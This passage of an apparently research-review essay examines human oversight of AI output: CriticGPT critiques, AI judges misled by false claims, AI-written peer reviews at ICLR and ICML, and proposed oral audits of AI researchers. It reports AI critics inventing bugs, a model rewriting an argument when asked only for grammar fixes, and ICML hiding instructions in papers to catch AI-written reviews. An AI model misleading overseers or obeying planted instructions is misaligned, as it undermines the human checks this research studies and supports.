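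This helps because, by the arithmetic above, when the model is right only 60.5% of the time, a judge needs to reject its wrong answers just over 1.5 times as often as its right ones.

Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI's output for these hard cases. Unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time where the AI's verdict was correct and 61.5% where it was wrong. With search results and quoted evidence but no verdict, the figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was correct, but made people significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer.

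Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who saw the evidence. Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because many of these raters could have done earlier rounds of the same task.

A written critique resembles the full output much more than it resembles quoted evidence, so it should help people a great deal when it is right and mislead them when it is wrong. AI judges can be misled too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier check could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Suppressing this effect also removed some helpful corrections.

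### Checking, noticing and rejecting

Someone who receives a critique may have to do three different things: confirm a fault it describes, notice a fault it leaves out, or reject a claimed fault that doesn't exist.

Confirming a critique is usually easiest. CriticGPT critiqued a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT wrote that a folder with a similar name would get through. One example is enough to prove that a bug exists, so a reviewer can try a file in "/safedir2" and see that the check lets it pass. The critique already gives the location, the explanation and the idea for a test, so the reviewer has to put almost nothing into words.

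Rejecting an invented bug is harder because no single test can prove that a bug doesn't exist. If a critique claims that the function sometimes opens the wrong file, a reviewer could test ten files without a failure and still not know whether the claim is false. To dismiss it confidently, they have to work out what the code does and why the failure can't happen. That is nearly the same work as writing a critique, and their reasoning has to hold up against a fluent argument that the bug is real. OpenAI found that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing CriticGPT's invented problems.

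To notice a fault that a critique has missed, people also need their own idea of what a good answer would contain, but this time nothing prompts them to use it. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project where people criticise AI-written video captions and a model then rewrites the captions. The paper asks for critiques that are accurate, complete and constructive. A reader can check a critique's accuracy one claim at a time, but to check whether it is complete, they have to go back to the video and look for everything else that might be wrong.

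People seem to neglect checking for errors that a model's critique missed. CriticGPT's contractors deleted comments more readily than they added them, and Trębacz says that some programmers at OpenAI have begun to rely on the automated review as proof that code is safe. A review that reports no bugs is weaker evidence than it looks, because Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms.

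AI judges make the same mistake. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI critics wrongly endorsed another model's solution to a visual puzzle far more often than they wrongly objected to one (20.2% versus 1.7% of cases for one pair of models). In at least 89% of their wrong approvals on these puzzles, the judges accepted the proposed rule and reran the solver's own examples without trying the rule on the grid that mattered. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people overseeing a coding agent were similarly satisfied with generic checks when no test failed.

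It would therefore be sensible for reviewers to write down what the answer needs to get right before they read the model's list of possible faults. For the function above, a reviewer might write that it must refuse every file outside the folder, including files reached through links. They could then check which requirements the critique misses. This takes a minute or two, and the reviewer still does the part of articulation that the critique would otherwise do for them.

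### Performance with help and skill without it

These experiments measured the gains from critiques only while people had the help. Neither Saunders and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues took the critiques away after a few months and asked the same people to find flaws alone. The freelancers in the second confirmation bias study worked for weeks, but they saw GPT-4's answer to every question, so their scores can't show whether their own judgment changed.

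Model-written critiques could strengthen or weaken people's own skill at finding errors. Confirming well-explained bugs may teach people what to look for, but it gives them little practice at finding bugs unprompted. Even if that lost practice doesn't matter for routine reviews, somebody has to keep the skill, since CriticGPT's training relied on contractors who could hide a bug, describe it accurately, and judge which critiques were good.

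The closest thing to long-term evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who returned to the same pool of crowd workers for a later round. Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer helped the more practised raters, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. So a tool that helps beginners can hinder people who have become good at the job, and a company that tested it only once would not find this out.

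Many of these raters had worked with AI help in between, which is mildly reassuring. But weaker raters may have dropped out, and nobody compared raters who had used the help with those who hadn't. In the main test of different kinds of help, each rater saw only one kind or none. Comparing later unaided scores across these groups would be a simple first check of whether ready-made verdicts slow learning.

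## AI-written peer reviews at a machine learning conference

Scientists who review papers for machine learning conferences do much the same work as expert overseers. They score something long and technical, then write about its strengths and weaknesses so that others can check their reasons. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews online, so outsiders can study what happens when experts have a model write their reviews. ICLR counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people for its 2026 conference.

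Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classed 15,899 ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated. Emi's company, Pangram, sells software that detects AI text. Its detector sorts each review into one of five classes, from fully human, through three degrees of AI editing, to fully AI-generated. More than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement.

Pangram also ran the detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that the detector rarely misclassifies reviews written without AI. It is much weaker evidence that the detector can tell whether a model wrote a review from scratch or rewrote the reviewer's own notes. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a rival detector, which its developers tested on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. It classed 5% of the reviews as fully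 AI-generated, while Pangram's classed 24% that way. The rival detector put most of the rest in an intermediate category, human reviews that a model had refined.

Nobody knows which detector is more accurate. The difference matters because a reviewer who has AI rewrite their notes may have judged the paper carefully, while one who uploads the paper and pastes in the AI's review has submitted its assessment as their own.

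### Higher scores and fewer complaints about the writing

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used Pangram's labels to compare about 9,000 human reviews with 9,000 fully AI-generated ones. They chose papers that had received one of each. The AI reviews averaged 4.43 and the human ones 4.13, on a scale from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept). They call this "a full point higher" in the abstract, but the difference between these averages is 0.3.

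Reviewers could give only even numbers, so the gap is about what would result if one in seven AI reviews gave the next score up. A paper typically gets about four reviews, so replacing one human review with an AI review would raise its average score by less than 0.1, which would matter only for borderline papers.

The reviews differed more in what they praised and criticised. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The table shows the approximate share of reviews that listed each point.

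| Point | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Lack of clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Poor writing and presentation | 12% | 4% |
| Weak comparisons with other work | 26% | 21% |
| Doubts about whether results generalise | 11% | 18% |
| Doubts about whether the method scales up | 3% | 7% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 17% | 16% |

The gap in complaints about clarity matters because people find out that a paper is confusing by trying to read it. A model can easily summarise a badly organised paper, and a reviewer who reads only the summary won't be confused. Similarly, a rater who reads two chatbot answers may notice that one is hard to follow, which a model's draft critique could easily omit.

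But doubts about generalising and scaling up apply to almost any machine learning paper. For *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers and found that the systems reused stock questions. The words "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers. No phrase of this kind appeared in even 1% of the real ICLR reviews.

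### The same papers but different reviewers

Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers, so differences in paper quality can't explain the higher scores in the AI reviews. But different people submitted the AI reviews and the human-written ones. Reviewers who let AI write their reviews may know less about the subject, have less time or be more generous, and any of these could have led them to give higher scores even if they had written the reviews themselves.

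The higher scores don't prove Emi's claim that reviewers are outsourcing their judgment to AI. Emi argues that scores wouldn't change if AI only reworded reviewers' opinions, but generous reviewers might also be the ones who use AI most. The shift in criteria is better evidence, although hurried reviewers might make stock complaints even without AI.

An earlier analysis suggests that many reviewers who use AI still judge papers for themselves. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) estimated how much of each review came from a model by comparing its vocabulary with samples of human and AI text. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, papers written largely without AI scored about 0.25 points higher in AI-aided reviews than in other reviews. Weaker papers accounted for most of this difference. Sharma and colleagues then had models write reviews without human help. The scores in these reviews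 were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad ones, but this problem was much smaller among human reviewers who used AI.

Baumann and colleagues tested whether review scores from ICLR 2026 predicted which papers the conference accepted. When they compared an accepted paper with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the human scores, because most papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of more scores is more reliable. ICLR had also told its area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, which reviews were flagged by two detectors as entirely AI-generated. Some chairs may have ignored those reviews.

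### A trial that banned AI for some papers

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of differences between reviewers by reporting a randomised trial, run at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Some reviewers could not use AI. Others could use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to look for strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers randomly chose 1,686 to go only to reviewers under the ban. The remaining 15,191 could go to reviewers under either rule.

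Average scores were 3.31 with the ban and 3.32 without it, on a scale from 1 to 6. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers reviewed under the ban and 26.5% of those reviewed without it. Letting reviewers use AI for reading and polishing therefore seems to have had almost no effect on which papers were accepted.

The trial is weaker evidence about AI-written reviews, because the permissive rule did not allow them and many reviewers in both groups broke the rules. In a sample of reviews, Pangram's detector classed 59% as human-written for papers under the ban and 37% for papers under the permissive rule. If AI involvement raises a score by as much as the gap at ICLR, adjusted for ICML's shorter scale, this 22-percentage-point difference would make the groups' average scores differ by only about 0.03 points. The trial's margin of error is about 0.04 points, so it could easily have missed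 such an effect.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 1,486 people who had worked on the reviews. Among reviewers banned from using AI, 22.5% admitted using it. Among those under the permissive rule, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, and 15% had used AI to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. One reviewer said they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". This is the most direct evidence of AI's judgment replacing a reviewer's own, but it comes from people who noticed the influence and were willing to report it. Among all reviewers who used AI, 57% felt more confident in their evaluations, and 20% reported a stronger sense of ownership, compared with 11% who reported a weaker one.

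### Neutral essays about money

Abdulhai and colleagues ran an experiment on whether AI changes the position a writer takes. They asked 100 crowd workers to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini and told the other 45 to write without AI. Of the people with a chatbot, 28 got little or no text from it and mostly used it for information or advice, if at all. The other 27 had it write a large part of the essay.

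Heavy users took a neutral position 69% more often than people without a chatbot. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 40% of essays would rise to 68%. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was.

People were randomly assigned to have a chatbot or not, but those who had one chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay, and might well have written a neutral one anyway. A fairer test would compare all 55 people who had a chatbot with the 45 who did not, because random assignment should have given the two groups similar opinions at the start. If AI had changed nobody's position, both groups would have written about the same share of neutral essays, however many of the heavy users' essays were neutral.

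The researchers also did not ask people for their views on money before they started writing. A neutral essay by a heavy user may therefore have misstated the writer's opinion, changed it or reported it accurately.

### When a grammar check changes the argument

People who write first and use AI only to correct their English should be safer. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this by asking models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. In one version, they asked only for grammar corrections.

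One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion but deleted "perhaps", so the student now sounds more certain of an argument that no longer makes sense. If the same mistake occurred in a rater's rationale, the explanation could support a different answer from the one the grade favors.

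However, the researchers had also given the models an expert's feedback on each essay's claims, evidence and reasoning. A model told to fix only the grammar might try to repair the argument too if it also has a list of the argument's weaknesses. In the paper's appendix, the researchers repeat the test without the feedback. They measured changes in meaning with software that represents each text as a point in space, with similar texts close together. On one version of this measure, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 with the feedback and 0.013 without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.033 and 0.012.

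Most of the shift came from combining a request for grammar edits with advice on the argument. The paper also reports large changes when it asked for "minimal" edits, but that prompt was actually an instruction to rewrite the essay at a similar length. A rater who asks only for grammar corrections probably runs a fairly small risk, especially with a stronger model than these. They should still reread the result, because a single reversed comparison can ruin a critique.

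### AI comments on reviews that people had written

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system commented on reviews after people had submitted them. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper under review, and rude remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its comments.

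The researchers randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group.

One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The AI replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2 and prompted the reviewer to specify what else they wanted to know. The reviewer changed the question to one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The AI had identified the problem with the question, but the reviewer still had to work out what to ask.

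Other reviewers did less of the work themselves. One had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The AI suggested two questions for the authors about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both in word for word. So a system meant to improve people's own criticisms can end up writing some of them.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews in which the reviewers adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result reflects cases where the feedback worked well. The revised reviews tended to be longer, and Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text.

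The effects across everyone selected for feedback were smaller but easier to trust, because they don't depend on who chose to revise. Reviews grew by 14 more words on average than in the control group. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to them, and reviewers wrote 5.5% longer answers to those replies. The feedback seems to have made criticisms more specific, but it did not significantly change average scores or acceptance rates, and the trial did not test whether the criticisms were correct.

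Some of the original reviews were written with AI help, since Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI use in about 27% of ICLR 2025 reviews. Like the experiments on the timing of AI help, the trial still supports letting people commit to a view before AI comments on it.

### What conferences allow

Conferences disagree about how much reviewing AI should do. Kim and colleagues describe these approaches from 2026:

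| Conference | Rule or experiment |
|---|---|
| CVPR and ECCV (computer vision) | Reviewers may not use AI |
| CHI (human-computer interaction) | AI may edit language, but reviewers may not show it the paper |
| ICML | Either no AI, or AI only for understanding papers and polishing reviews |
| ICLR | Reviewers must disclose AI use and take responsibility for the result |
| AAAI (artificial intelligence) | Organisers add labelled AI reviews to the human ones |
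| NeurIPS (machine learning) | Volunteers randomly assigned to no AI, open-ended AI help or structured AI help |

ICLR (2025) required reviewers to disclose AI use, although Abdulhai and colleagues say it banned AI-written reviews. Emi points out that submitting an entirely AI-written review could still violate the conference's code of ethics.

Bans on AI use are hard to enforce. ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers under its ban, directing any AI that read the papers to include two particular phrases in its output. This exposed about 1.5% of the reviews, far below the share of reviewers who admitted using AI. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the conference rejected 497 papers by reviewers it had caught.

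Some evidence supports using more AI in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and committee members at AAAI preferred its AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The AI misread some equations and tables, and had trouble judging which problems mattered most. Human reviewers also miss a lot. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught an error that researchers had planted.

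But AAAI labelled its AI reviews and also collected human reviews. When a reviewer secretly submits an AI review, the area chair counts it as an independent expert opinion. Agreement between reviews can then mislead the chair, as it can when raters copy the same chatbot. Baumann and colleagues report that fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 resembled one another slightly more than other reviews did.

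ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* for 2027 addresses this problem more directly. It requires anyone who uses AI to write or edit a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the AI. The conference can then check whether the final review departs from the original assessment. Reviewers could have AI write the "original" too, which the policy forbids but the conference may struggle to detect. Still, companies could apply the same rule to a rater's rough first line.

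### Substituted judgment and lost skill

It is fairly clear that some experts submit a model's judgment as their own, even when a conference forbids it and their professional reputation is at stake. The number who do so is much less certain, because detectors give conflicting results and surveys depend on people admitting it. A company whose specialist did this would lose its independent check on the model.

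This can happen without the specialist losing any skill. A professor who pastes in an AI review the night before a deadline might write an excellent one with a free afternoon. The ICLR data contain only what people submitted, and nobody tested how well the same reviewers could critique papers alone, either before or after they began using AI. Even a steady decline in review quality could come from heavier workloads or less experienced reviewers.

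Inexperienced reviewers, like junior developers, may never acquire the skill. PhD students made up 37% of respondents to the ICML survey, and many of them are presumably still learning to review.

ICML could begin to study this with the willing reviewers it has already randomly assigned, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. It could ask both groups to review papers with planted errors in a supervised session without AI. One round of reviewing is probably too little practice to make a measurable difference, and many people broke the ban, so a useful trial would have to keep reviewers under the same rule for several years and check more closely who used AI.

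## Oral audits of AI researchers' understanding

Interviewing reviewers about a paper is one way to find out whether they have submitted a model's judgment as their own. Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to do something similar with their own researchers, who increasingly direct work that AI carries out. They quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

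Under their proposal, independent auditors inside the company pick a piece of research, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. The work may include hundreds of code changes. The auditors study it without telling the people responsible, then call them at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but they have to answer from their own understanding.

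The auditors expect more depth on some subjects than on others:

| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| No more than the field knows | What happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does |

For each important point, someone present must be able to answer questions, but no one has to know everything. A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills a gap, or fail. If it fails, the company pauses the work and every release that depends on it, including internal ones, until the team shows that it understands what it built. A unit that keeps failing loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw what it has already released. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

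Nobody has tried oral audits of AI researchers' understanding yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to employees', which would make such audits feasible, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

### How much understanding is enough

The audits put into practice an idea from *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which argues that every oversight job requires a minimum of human understanding, called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Without AI help, people above the threshold can find unsupported steps and contradictions in an output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it when the system fails, and recognise when to stop and escalate. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another. To meet the threshold, a software engineer doesn't need to remember a language's syntax, but does need to know what the code assumes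 and how it can fail.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly at the threshold, because AI hides gaps in people's understanding until something unusual happens. They offer no data for this, and a gradual decline seems just as likely. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. These results show no sign of a sudden drop, but with only three small groups, they can't rule one out.

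Lin and colleagues also don't explain how to find the threshold. Bodkin and colleagues leave it to auditors to decide whether a team's gaps are serious. This gives a company something to act on, but it makes the standard depend on the auditor.

The audits also cover only part of what Lin and colleagues propose. Explaining how a system works is mostly reconstruction, but they also suggest giving engineers code with a planted bug and doctors patient records with planted errors. Finding those errors is much closer to critique, since a person can explain a design fluently and still miss a fault in it. Adding a planted fault to each audit would be an easy improvement.

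### What a follow-up question can find

Universities have long examined people orally on written work, as when doctoral candidates defend a thesis. Bodkin and colleagues compare their audits to this practice and to the licensing of pilots and nuclear plant operators. The audits would differ from university examinations mainly in covering a sample of projects rather than every candidate, and in placing the consequences on the project rather than the person examined.

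The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has chosen a simpler requirement for 2027: authors must submit a video in which one of them explains the paper. The program committee justifies this in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) by saying that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rule is hard to combine with anonymous review, which STOC used in 2026.

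A video takes little enough effort to require from everyone, but nobody can interrupt it with questions. Bodkin and colleagues show why this matters with an invented example, which they had Claude draft. A team has built a system that trains many versions of a model, scores them and sends the best one to other teams. The team leader describes the system well and justifies the scoring method. An auditor asks what happens when a training run stops early, and the leader says the system excludes it. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague finds that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be chosen as the best. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although the leader's explanation would have made an excellent video.

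In the second invented example, an engineer gets a strange result on one test, reruns it and reports only the second result. The engineer can list three possible causes of the strange result but admits having no good reason for discarding the first run. The engineer passes with recommendations, because the audit measures understanding and the mistake was one of scientific judgment.

The distinction keeps the grade simple but is awkward for oversight. Overseers are supposed to understand an AI's work so that they can judge it well, and this engineer didn't judge it well.

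Little is known about how often people submit good work that they can't explain. The closest measurements come from programming. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students with a coding agent built better games but understood their own code less well, and Shen and Tamkin found a similar weakness in developers. These participants had worked on the code only briefly and had little reason to care about it afterwards, whereas an AI researcher may spend months on a project. They also answered fixed questions, with no examiner to follow up on vague answers. And we can't tell from a difference in average scores how many people would fail an audit.

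### Fewer comments on longer changes

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that people are already reviewing AI research code less closely. They analysed 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. In early 2024, before coding agents were common, human reviewers left about 4.0 comments per thousand changed lines in the code they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes with no detectable AI use and 1.4 on changes with detectable AI use.

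Part of this steep fall comes from dividing by lines. The same data imply that the average reviewed change received about 1.5 comments in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026. Over the same period, the average length grew from about 370 lines to 600 for changes without detectable AI use and 770 for changes with it. Longer changes account for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the fall. This is only partly reassuring, because a longer change needs more reading. But the line counts include automatically generated files and copied libraries, which reviewers have little reason to study.

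The share of code changes that a person reviewed at all hardly moved. It was about 78% in early 2024. In June 2026, it was 79% for changes without detectable AI use and 71% for changes with it, but this gap disappears when the researchers give more weight to repositories with more regular contributors. For 42 accounts that submit code in bulk, the share fell from about half to 20%, though it was still 44% in repositories that were active throughout the study.

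Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to add, or an AI reviewer may already have made the obvious points. Bodkin and colleagues would use such figures only to help choose what to audit, which seems right.

### When people decide to check an agent

Interviews suggest that people check an agent's work mainly when they think a mistake would have serious consequences. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. One reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions in meetings that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

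Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the result, often with shortcuts such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject, which is when they were least able to catch a mistake. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they all "looked legit". A company's records would show a thorough review, but an auditor could probably find the gap in the developer's understanding with a few questions.

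Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews were in summer 2025, and agents now take on much longer jobs, which are harder to review afterwards.

People also check an AI's work less after it has done well. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they examined a system's work at first but became "mindless" once it was doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

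Their coding experiment helps explain why checking so often fails. People fixed the hidden defect in the agent's code in only 28 of 71 attempts, even though they did more than run the required tests in all but six. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the bill should come to zero.

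In 35 attempts, people produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. So the most common problem was not knowing what to test. This is consistent with the argument for having reviewers write down what a good answer must get right before they look at the AI's version. Asking people how sure they are would be much less useful, since they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed the defect.

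The people who found the defects spent almost twice as long on the task, and more of that time without typing. One warning sign that Bodkin and colleagues propose is how often staff question or correct an agent, but someone reading carefully may look idle in the logs.

### Cost, rehearsal and growing output

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about three months, 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, not counting onboarding and setting up access. A large AI company could easily afford this. Finding the auditors would be harder, because they need to know as much as the researchers and be willing to fail a company whose cooperation they depend on. Bodkin and colleagues propose a board to oversee the auditors, and would ultimately prefer a legal requirement under which companies can't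 choose their own auditors.

The pilot may also be too easy to declare a success. One of its goals is for two auditors to agree on at least 90% of their ratings for each subject. If failures are rare, meeting this goal means little, because two auditors who each failed one subject in 20 at random would agree 90.5% of the time.

A more basic objection is that AI output is growing faster than anyone can examine it. The reply is that auditors need only a sample. If a share $f$ of projects would fail and auditors pick $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

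$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f$ at 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one badly understood project. The total number of projects doesn't appear in the formula, so 17 audits would work almost as well for a company producing ten times as much. That makes a small sample good for discovering that a company has widely lost track of its own research, but poor for catching each dangerous project. If 5% of projects are badly understood and output grows tenfold, ten times as many badly understood projects get through. Passing all 17 audits would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 16%.

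Teams might also rehearse. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and a rule that staff must say which answers they learned only after finishing the work. Cramming would make staff across the company seem to understand their work better than they do, although a team that studies its code for three days does end up understanding it. If half the teams that don't understand their work could pass anyway, auditors would need 35 audits instead of 17 in the example above.

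Some people with good judgment are bad at explaining it. Under the proposal, auditors should allow for anxiety, disability and limited fluency, give people time, and repeat answers back to check that they understood correctly. Results must not affect anyone's performance review, and a colleague can answer instead. These protections are sensible, but a nervous researcher will still feel pressure when a release depends on their answers. Auditors could also let people show what they know with fewer words, for example by predicting what the code will do with a given input.

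The opposite error may be more common, since people fluently defended photographs they had never chosen. Auditors can more safely ask how something works than why someone chose it, because they can check the answer against the code.

Finally, people may not need to understand the work if AI reviews it better than they do. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that AI review is adequate by itself. Lin and colleagues add that more reliable AI gives people less practice at handling rare failures. CriticGPT's results make these replies less convincing for ordinary bugs. The replies are stronger when people must decide whether to trust an AI that does both the research and the reviewing, because another review by the same AI can't settle that question.

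### What an audit could show about AI drafting

Suppose a researcher has a model write the report on an experiment, edits it lightly and approves it. The report alone can't show whether the researcher made the judgments in it, but an auditor could ask why one unusual result was dismissed. If the researcher can't say, or gives a reason that contradicts the report, they probably didn't make that judgment themselves.

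But the audit wouldn't show that AI drafting caused the problem. The researcher may also have let AI run the experiment, and might have understood it just as poorly after writing the report without AI. To separate the effect of drafting from the effect of running the experiment, a company could take experiments run by AI, randomly assign some researchers to write their own reports and others to edit a model's draft, and audit both groups. Even this would measure only how well they understood those experiments, not whether they were losing skill.

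AI drafting also weakens some of the auditors' evidence. Auditors are supposed to check design documents and decision records for signs that the team understood its work at the time, and to count missing documents against the team. But a model can produce these documents in minutes. A few rough notes that people wrote before they saw a model's draft would be better evidence.

An audit is useful practice because people must organise an explanation themselves and respond to objections, but they would attend too few of them. Twenty-two audits with four people each provide 88 places in three months, so in a research staff of 1,000 the average person would attend one about every three years. Most of the benefit would have to come from people keeping up their understanding in case they were audited. Bodkin and colleagues expect this, but the experiment they cite, by Mosier and colleagues, found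 no significant effect of making pilots accountable.

Shorter and more frequent exercises would probably do more to maintain the skill. Lin and colleagues suggest asking people to state their assumptions before the AI answers, and occasionally to explain a piece of work without its help. They warn that people will start typing stock phrases if asked too often, and would save such requests for new, uncertain or high-stakes work. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers to keep them attentive.

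A similar audit could work for raters. Once a month, a supervisor could call a rater, bring up two answers the rater had recently compared, and ask why they rejected one of them. The supervisor could then show the rater a new pair with a planted error and ask the same question.
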